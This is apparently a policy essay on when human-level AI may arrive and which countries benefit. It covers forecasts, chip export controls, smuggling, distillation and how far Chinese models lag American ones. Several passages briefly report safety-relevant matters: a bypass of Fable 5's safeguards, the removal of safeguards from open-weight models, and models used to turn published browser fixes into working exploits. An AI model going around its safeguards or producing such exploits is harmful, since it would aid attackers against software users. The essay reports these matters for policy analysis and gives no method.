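The panel's 2050 date is therefore probably too late, though nobody can say by how much. An accountant's job is much messier than a mathematics test. And as Todd notes, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

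### How much is about definitions

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting dates for different events. The AI Futures Project could be right about AI researchers in 2027 and the panel right about nearly all office occupations in 2050, because the panel's definition covers every sector and requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

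The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the substance is nearly the same. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. The median date was 2116 for occupations but 2047 for tasks, a date also given in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

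But differences in definition do not explain the largest gap between current forecasts. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder to build than AI that beats a good professional at office work. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028, while the panel's median expert gives the easier one a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it is reached this century.

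The dates of the surveys explain a little of this, since the panel answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The main disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project expects something like this to begin in 2027. Someone who thinks the need for chips, experiments or good judgment will still slow research has no reason to expect one milestone to follow another within months.

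Forecasters can also disagree widely about something easy to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026.

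### Where the forecasters come from

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 30 years among researchers from Asia and 74 years among those from North America, or about 2046 and 2090, counting from the survey in 2016.

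The survey grouped people by where they earned their first degree, so a researcher who studied in Beijing and worked in California counted as Asian. The gap is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese and American laboratories expected.

It is unclear whether the gap has lasted. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, which makes it hard to compare with the original survey. The 2022 survey kept nearly all the original questions, so it is easier to compare, but it also predates ChatGPT. By 2023 the median for researchers as a whole had moved to 2047, close to what the Asian group had said seven years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's published medians compare experts, superforecasters and the public, not regions. The 2017 result is therefore best treated as historical, but it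 is still a reason to check who is in a sample before relying on its median.

### Three milestones, and whom they affect

Human-level AI would reach people at different times. Automating AI research, most desk work and physical work would each affect different people first, so it helps to consider them separately.

Automating AI research is the milestone with the earliest forecasts, and it would mainly affect the companies that do it. Their researchers might lose their jobs or supervise thousands of AI systems, and their owners would get better models sooner. Office workers in Tarvia might not notice a change until those models went on sale. Automating coding is a step towards this milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for that step from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counted coding as automated once an AI company would sooner lay off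 all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Automating most desk work would affect banks, ministries, call centres and their employees. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts when AI will be able to do something close to this, but its definition of AGI allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human. An AI accountant at that price would count as AGI, but few Tarvian firms would pay for it. AI may therefore be able to do a job well before using it saves money, especially where wages are low.

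Automating physical work would affect farmers, builders, cleaners and nurses. None of the late-2026 forecasts in the table dates this milestone separately. The 2116 median for full automation of labour includes it, but is too sensitive to wording to be much use. Negele and colleagues found that progress on physical tasks had lagged behind progress on cognitive ones, and that impressive robot demonstrations often depended on remote human operators. Developers are now building simulated worlds in which robots can practise, which could reduce the need for slow and expensive training in the real world.

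The three milestones could still arrive close together. If automated researchers worked on robotics, they might solve in months the control problems that have limited robots for decades. Manufacturers would then have to build the robots at a price a farmer in Tarvia could afford.

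## How the arrival date affects which countries get there first

Chip plants, data centres and power stations take years to build, and skilled workers take years to train. If human-level AI arrives soon, countries will have to build it with what they already have or have nearly finished, which favours the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. If it arrives later, other countries will have had time to catch up, although the leaders will have kept building too.

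### What a country could finish in time

Sytsma collected construction times to estimate how quickly a country that is behind in hardware could catch up. A chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5. If a country started both in January 2027, the chip plant would open between mid-2029 and mid-2033 and the data centre between spring 2028 and mid-2032.

Sytsma's model of two competing economies also includes a force that narrows the hardware gap as technology spreads and the follower invests. At the rates in the study, this force halves the gap every 1.9 to 6.9 years if nothing else acts on it. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute on its territory as China. Because the model measures the gap as a logarithm, halving it would reduce that ratio to about 2.6 to one (√7). The last column below applies Sytsma's rates to the seven-to-one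 ratio.

| Human-level AI arrives by the end of | Chip plant started in January 2027 | Data centre started in January 2027 | Newest researchers | What remains of a 7-to-1 hardware gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Not open, even at the fastest | Open only if it took under two years | People already in the field | 2.5–4.9 to one |
| 2032 | Open unless it took over six years | Open, even at the slowest | Today's undergraduates | 1.2–2.9 to one |
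| 2040 | Open, with time for a second | Open, with time for a second | Today's ten-year-olds | 1.0–1.6 to one |

The last column probably overstates how well China would do. The American share of new AI compute has been rising, so something is currently outweighing the force that closes the gap. One possible explanation, included in Sytsma's model, is that a richer leading country can spend part of its extra income on more hardware.

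If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2028, its chips will come from plants that already exist or are under construction, mostly in Taiwan. A government that started tomorrow might finish a data centre, but it would have to buy the chips from the same suppliers as everyone else. It could not train new researchers in two years, so it would have to hire experienced ones from elsewhere. The United States would be the most likely to get there first, and China would need better methods to make up for its shortage of chips.

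By the early 2030s, many countries could have new data centres and some could have new chip plants, though an ordinary chip plant could not replace TSMC's. Europe is a useful test of how much the extra years would help, since it has money, engineers and ASML. Negele and colleagues found that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute, pays much more than the United States for electricity, and has AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The Europe 2031 projection leaves its share of compute unchanged. A government that waited until 2030 to start a chip plant would have to build it in less than three years to have it by the end of 2032.

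If human-level AI arrives after 2040, today's ranking would be a much weaker guide to which countries get there first. In GCRI's 2017 survey all six Chinese projects were small, yet by 2025 China was second only to the United States in notable models. If chips last four years, as in the earlier example, a company would replace its entire stock at least three times before the end of 2040. The chips that American companies own now would therefore give them no direct advantage, though their customers, profits and engineers might. By then, India could have used its many AI specialists to build frontier laboratories, and the Gulf states could have moved from hosting data centres to training their own leading models, but neither is likely without a reliable supply of chips.

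The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of Oxford and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the United States and China have opposite weaknesses. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) reports that they see the United States as having the best chips and models but an ageing grid, and China as having plenty of power and manufacturing but too few advanced chips. If the race ended in 2028, China's chip shortage would be the worse weakness, because spare electricity can't train a model without chips. Over 14 years both countries could fix their shortages, but the American task looks easier, since many companies know how to build a power station and very few can make a leading AI chip.

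### American controls on chips for China

China's shortage is partly a result of American policy. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls have tightened over the long term, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but there have been several reversals.

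In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide system of chip licences that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fall within American export limits. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

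Later in 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has about as much raw computing power as the H100 and more memory. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

For months, Nvidia shipped few H200 chips to China. American officials had licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers by July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). But that month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler does not seem to have caused the delay, since three people told reporters that he had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according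 to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Chinese officials were also limiting the trade, admitting the first H200s only in August, case by case, for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

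Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. It stopped shipping them in November, which put the future of the licensing agreement in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's sales guidance no longer includes these chips.

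The same week, BIS restricted another route, in which Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of compute. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s, just over 1% of the 57,000 in the earlier example of a frontier training run.

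The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips would be diverted. American buyers are exempt. A Brazilian company that wants to build its own data centre therefore has to allow time for a licence application as well as construction.

### Smuggling and China's own chips

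Smugglers have weakened the export controls, though nobody knows exactly how much. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

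Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, but not of how much. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 is about eight times the 80,000 licensed chips in the calculation above. If the estimate is roughly right, the controls have made chips scarcer in China without cutting off the supply.

China's own chipmakers are also filling some of the gap. James reports that Chinese-made chips now lead the Chinese market, but this is limited evidence of success because the US and Chinese governments have both restricted the main foreign competitor. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and it depends on memory chips that China has trouble making.

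### When the controls help, and whom

US export controls reduce China's supply of chips immediately. They may also help Chinese chipmakers, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better products. That effect takes years to build up, so the controls should help the United States most if human-level AI arrives soon.

Suppose Chinese developers could import 100 units of compute a year without export controls but only 20 with them, and that Chinese plants now make another 10. Suppose also that Chinese output grows by 40% a year without controls and by 70% with them, while imports stay flat. After two years, China would be getting about 120 units a year without controls and 49 with them. The two annual totals would be equal after nearly five years, and from then on China would get more compute each year with the controls than without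 them.

The result is very sensitive to these invented numbers. If the controls raised growth only to 50%, the totals would take more than seven years to meet, and if they did not raise it at all, the totals would never meet. Without controls, imports would probably rise, because the global supply of AI compute is growing quickly, and this would also delay when the totals meet.

Huang argued against controls in April 2026, when he told an interviewer that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He has an interest in selling chips, but he could still be right about the long run.

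One reply is that China would pursue independence in chipmaking even without American controls. Its limits on H200 imports support this, since a government that only wanted more compute would have let all the chips in. If so, the controls do little to speed up Chinese chipmaking. They also may not deprive China of many chips, because its own government would have refused some of them.

A stronger reply is that the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. This slows the Chinese industry directly and could outweigh the help it gets from captive customers. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could fall even further behind Nvidia by 2028, which suggests the industry will not make up for the lost imports by then. The case that the controls help the United States in the short run is therefore fairly strong. Their effect on China's position in 2040 is much less certain, because it depends on whether Chinese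 engineers can learn to make the equipment themselves.

### Why the reason for the date matters

If human-level AI arrives early, probably only a few builders will be able to make it. There are important exceptions. For example, it might arrive early because it turned out to be cheap to build, in which case more builders could afford it.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, treats the speed of AI progress and the ease of copying it as separate questions. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser when the chip controls began, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to build the most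 advanced AI. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

Sullivan and Feldman's advice on chip controls depends on the scenario. If superintelligence is achievable, hard to copy and China is racing, they expect the United States to tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. If copying is easy, controls could still slow a China that relied on theft or imitation, but would be nearly useless against one with good chips of its own. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, they think controls might even hinder the spread of American systems abroad.

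The essay's axes do not include the arrival date of human-level AI or the cost of building it. The cost could greatly affect who is able to build it. If someone discovered how to reach human level with a hundredth of the 57,000 chips used in the earlier training run, the 570 chips needed would cost about $17 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. A Chinese company could rent that many abroad without reaching the threshold in the new American rule. If that discovery came in 2028, human-level AI would arrive very early and the number of possible builders would be very large.

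Now suppose human-level AI arrives in the 2040s because it needs a tenth of the world's AI compute at once. By comparison, the 100-megawatt run in the earlier example would use only about 0.3% of the power capacity that the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. If compute were divided as Europe 2031 projects for 2031, only the United States and China would each have at least a tenth of the total. Europe would have half of what it needed, and the remaining countries would have to pool nearly everything they had. Countries other than the United States and China would have had more time to build, but the compute they needed would have grown faster than their supply.

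Human-level AI could also arrive late because researchers lack an important idea. Today's stock of chips would then be a poor guide to who gets there first, and a small laboratory might have a chance. The leaders would still have an advantage, because they can run more experiments and quickly adopt ideas that others publish. A war over Taiwan might also delay everyone by cutting off the chip supply, and the ranking afterwards would then depend on who could replace TSMC's factories first.

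We can therefore learn more about concentration from a forecaster's reasons than from the date alone. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, largely because of evidence that AI is already speeding up work at one well-supplied company. If the group is right for that reason, today's leaders will probably get there first. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is harder to interpret, because panellists could give the same date while expecting different obstacles.

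### What governments do when they expect it soon

Governments have to act before anyone knows when human-level AI will arrive, so their expectations affect which countries will be able to build it. In a 2025 speech quoted by Negele and colleagues, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected this in 2026. A government that expects human-level AI in 2050 has little reason to rush to build data centres, and may have lost years by the time it changes its mind.

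Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They recommend that von der Leyen commission a report on how Europe should prepare. A report would suit that window, but it would come very late if AGI arrived in 2028. If the Commission spent 2027 on the report, it would have a year left, which is too short to build a data centre even at the fastest pace.

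Expecting human-level AI to arrive early encourages American officials to treat its development as a race. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that many leaders of the frontier laboratories think larger models and more compute could produce superintelligence within three to five years, and he argues that this would transform American strategy. In the most dangerous scenario they describe, Sullivan and Feldman would consider a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, with the government using emergency powers over industry. They also raise the possibility of an agreement with China to slow development, though they think it would be fragile.

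Current policy reflects some of this thinking. At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, said the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access, it called the chips "super intelligence" technology. Politicians and press officers may use such language without having a particular date in mind, but the policy is what one would expect from officials who thought the next few years would be decisive.

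If American officials expect human-level AI by 2028, they have reason to restrict chip exports and direct electricity and money to the leading companies. Fewer countries can then obtain chips, so the work becomes more concentrated even if the officials are wrong about the date. If human-level AI arrives in 2040 instead, Malaysia and Brazil may have lost years when they could have been building. They might also have turned to Chinese suppliers, which would give China's chipmakers the foreign customers they now lack.

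A country like Tarvia mainly has to decide what to start now. If its government expects human-level AI by 2028, building a chip plant to prepare would waste money, and a contract for reliable access to someone else's models would be more useful. If it expects human-level AI after 2040, it has time to educate researchers and perhaps develop part of a chip industry. Sullivan and Feldman advise the American government to plan for the scenario it thinks most likely, while preferring policies that work in several scenarios or are easy to reverse. Tarvia could follow this advice by building a power station first, because it will need the electricity whether it runs AI on local chips or only keeps its shoe factories going.

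## How quickly others obtain the leaders' capabilities

A country that loses the race to human-level AI may still have it soon afterwards. How soon depends on how the winner's capabilities reach other developers and users, who may learn only an idea or may obtain a complete working model.

### Routes out of the laboratory

The easiest way for competitors to obtain a capability is to read about the method behind it. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, and their competitors adopted it. Competitors still need chips, data and experience to use a published method well, but they can sometimes work out a method without a paper. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it kept most of the method secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, which is a large part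 of what a competitor needs to know. The Chinese company DeepSeek worked out its own method and released a similar model, R1, in January 2025, 130 days behind the frontier according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

Engineers who change jobs take with them knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and reached the frontier within a few years, but they also raised billions of dollars and rented American compute.

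Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This copies the skills that the questions draw out, usually for much less than it cost to develop them, but not the weights or the training method. Imitation alone will rarely make the new model better than the one it copies. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so outsiders can't distil one that a laboratory keeps to itself.

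CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) calls doing this without permission "adversarial distillation" and describes it as one way Chinese developers get around their shortage of chips. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

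The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattack tests support the accusation. That would make sense if American models refuse such work, leaving a copier little to learn from. But another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, shows the opposite pattern. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model lagged less in cyber skills than in general ability.

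Users who download an open-weight model get the finished product, and no supplier can later take it away, but they don't learn from it how to build the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

The user also needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would cost about $1 million at the price assumed earlier. A Tarvian ministry could afford that, but a village clinic could not and might have to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

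Better algorithms and more chips let a follower match the leaders' earlier capabilities without copying. The compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply a developer's effective compute by about nine each year. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute, which is roughly China's position relative to the United States, would be about ten months behind if its methods were equally good. Most measured lags are shorter, which suggests that Chinese developers make up for some of their chip shortage by copying or by using their chips better, though the one-to-seven ratio compares countries, not laboratories.

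Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the complete model at once, even if the laboratory had never released it. The thief would still need chips to run it and would not learn how to train its successor.

Most people pay for access to a model. They can use it the day it goes on sale without owning any chips, but they don't get the model itself or the means to make one. Their access can also end suddenly, as it did for Anthropic customers in June 2026.

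### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the capability lag compare a follower's test scores with leaders' earlier scores to find when a leader first did as well. They differ mainly in the tests they use.

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025. Barry and a colleague at Epoch AI have since measured cyber skills separately and found a lag of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

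CAISI (2026) uses a statistical method designed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability increases. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

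By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable in April 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5 had been eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model on CAISI's scale. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

Raschka uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. He counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a public closed model had scored at least as well.

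| Measured by | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Broad index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Same index | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | Five subject areas, some tests private | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Four subject areas, some tests private | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber skills |
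| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Broad index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | Same index | 6 months |

The lag for open-weight models is a reasonable guide to China's lag, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Some Chinese companies also sell closed models, but these have not been clearly better. In Epoch AI's data from May, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

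The lag has no clear trend. Epoch AI's figure rose by a month, but the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Raschka's figures for major releases rose from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

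### Why test scores can mislead

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 showed how much estimates of China's lag depend on the test. American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but the new model beat the best American ones at one kind of coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up. Raschka's method, however, puts the same model about three months behind.

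A follower can look closer than it is because developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI, which committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, found a gap of eight months. Developers may also train on public test questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

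Easy tests also hide differences between models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview both scored at least 95% on each of three sets of high-school mathematics problems. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

Other problems make a follower look further behind than it is. Testers may not get the best out of an unfamiliar model, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The choice of subjects also affects the measured gap. CAISI's May assessment gave cyber skills a fifth of the total weight, which might suit a defence ministry but not an accountant. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, the software developer Bochinski (2026) ran Kimi K3 alongside Claude and could not tell them apart in his ordinary work.

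The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the month after its release, only because Moonshot had not yet released a better model.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind by CAISI's tests but only 3.4 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index. It notes that this is the lag at one level of ability, which the best closed model had already moved well beyond. To know how much better the leader is now, we also need to know how fast it is improving.

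### The same lag can hide a growing gap

If ability doubles every *d* months, a leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as a follower *L* months behind. The table compares METR's current estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months with its early 2025 estimate of every seven months.

| Lag | Gap if ability doubles every 7 months | Gap if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
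| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

The longest time horizon METR has estimated for a public model is 27 hours. A follower six months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours at the slower pace of growth and 8.5 hours at the faster one.

Mozilla's figures suggest that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones. Their horizons double every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the 4.4-month lag would disappear in about 11 months, though the other measurements don't show the lag shrinking steadily. By Mozilla's calculation, the current lag equals a 1.74-fold gap in task length, which is how much closed models improve in 4.4 months.

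Whether a gap of this size matters depends on the work. Mozilla says both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, which would cover much of what a Tarvian accountant does in a day. The gap matters more in research, cyberattacks and other work where a slightly better model can do something its rivals can't. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

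Closed developers may also gain an advantage that is harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train their models directly on feedback from users. Open-weight developers see less of this feedback because many users run the models on their own machines.

### Models that only some people can use

All the lags above start from the date a leading model became public, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Epoch AI's data from May, for example, includes a Google DeepMind mathematics system that the company had not released. If a laboratory keeps a model private for three months, a rival four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the laboratory, unless the rival is keeping a model private too.

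Laboratories also give some models only to selected users. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in their own code, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

These partners had a better model than Anthropic's ordinary customers. CAISI measured how far each model could get in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57%, while Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public flagship until June, scored 38%. The advantage over other companies' models was less consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also on public sale, beat Mythos Preview 71% to 66% on another cybersecurity test, though CAISI had turned off some of the safeguards that customers get.

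The clearest cases of foreign access before June's restrictions are British and Indian. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the UK's AI Security Institute helped test the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This gave early access to a government body, but not to British hospitals or companies. Also in June, a few Indian organisations received Mythos Preview through Glasswing, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Their names are undisclosed.

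Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, according to Raschka. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The order did not cover older models, so the Indian organisations should have been able to keep using Mythos Preview.

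American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply it to some "trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and institutions (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The department then lifted the controls, and access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). The trusted partners therefore had a head start of about five days. Anthropic also added a filter to block attempts to write exploits (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, 2026).

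### Security and the people left out

American officials worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, according to *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026). Anthropic understood that the June order was a response to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the company called the order disproportionate.

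The general security argument is stronger than that example. A model that finds thousands of flaws for defenders could do the same for attackers, and keeping it from most people for a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws. If a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used program, a Tarvian who installs the update is safer too, even without access to the model.

Bochinski exaggerated when he objected in July that a Chinese model of similar quality is available without the limits placed on American models, and that those limits therefore constrain only American customers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 also never produced the most serious type of exploit, which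 the best American models produced in about half of the tasks.

But his objection gets stronger with time. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. By October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Restrictions on American models therefore seem to give defenders several extra months, but probably not years.

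*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The June order is an example, because one government cut off a product that people in many other countries were already using.

A Tarvian bank that had moved its customer service to Fable 5 that week would have lost the model overnight. It could have gone back to an older Anthropic model. From 16 June, it could also have downloaded GLM-5.2, which was three to six months behind, though it would have needed enough chips to run it. A government that relies on foreign AI under contract might want to keep an open-weight model running on local hardware as a backup.

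## Whether the first country's lead would last

The best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. If China reached human-level AI that long after the United States, the delay might hardly matter twenty years later, or the two economies might never be comparable again. The outcome depends on whether other countries catch up faster than the leader can build on its lead.

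In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other strengths that would let an actor achieve "complete world domination". The obvious route is military. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could gain such an advantage by outgrowing everyone else economically, without attacking anybody or breaking international rules.

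The decisive economic advantage that Sytsma studies is less extreme. It is a self-reinforcing lead that the follower cannot close in time to matter. Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A country only 10% richer than its rival might have this advantage if the gap is growing, while a country ten times as rich does not have it if the gap is slowly closing. A leader with this advantage also cannot necessarily force others to obey.

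### How an intelligence explosion could widen a lead

A small lead could become a large one most quickly through an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described. Sytsma uses estimates by Eth and Davidson, who put recent AI software progress at about one doubling every six months and think automating AI research could make it three to six times as fast.

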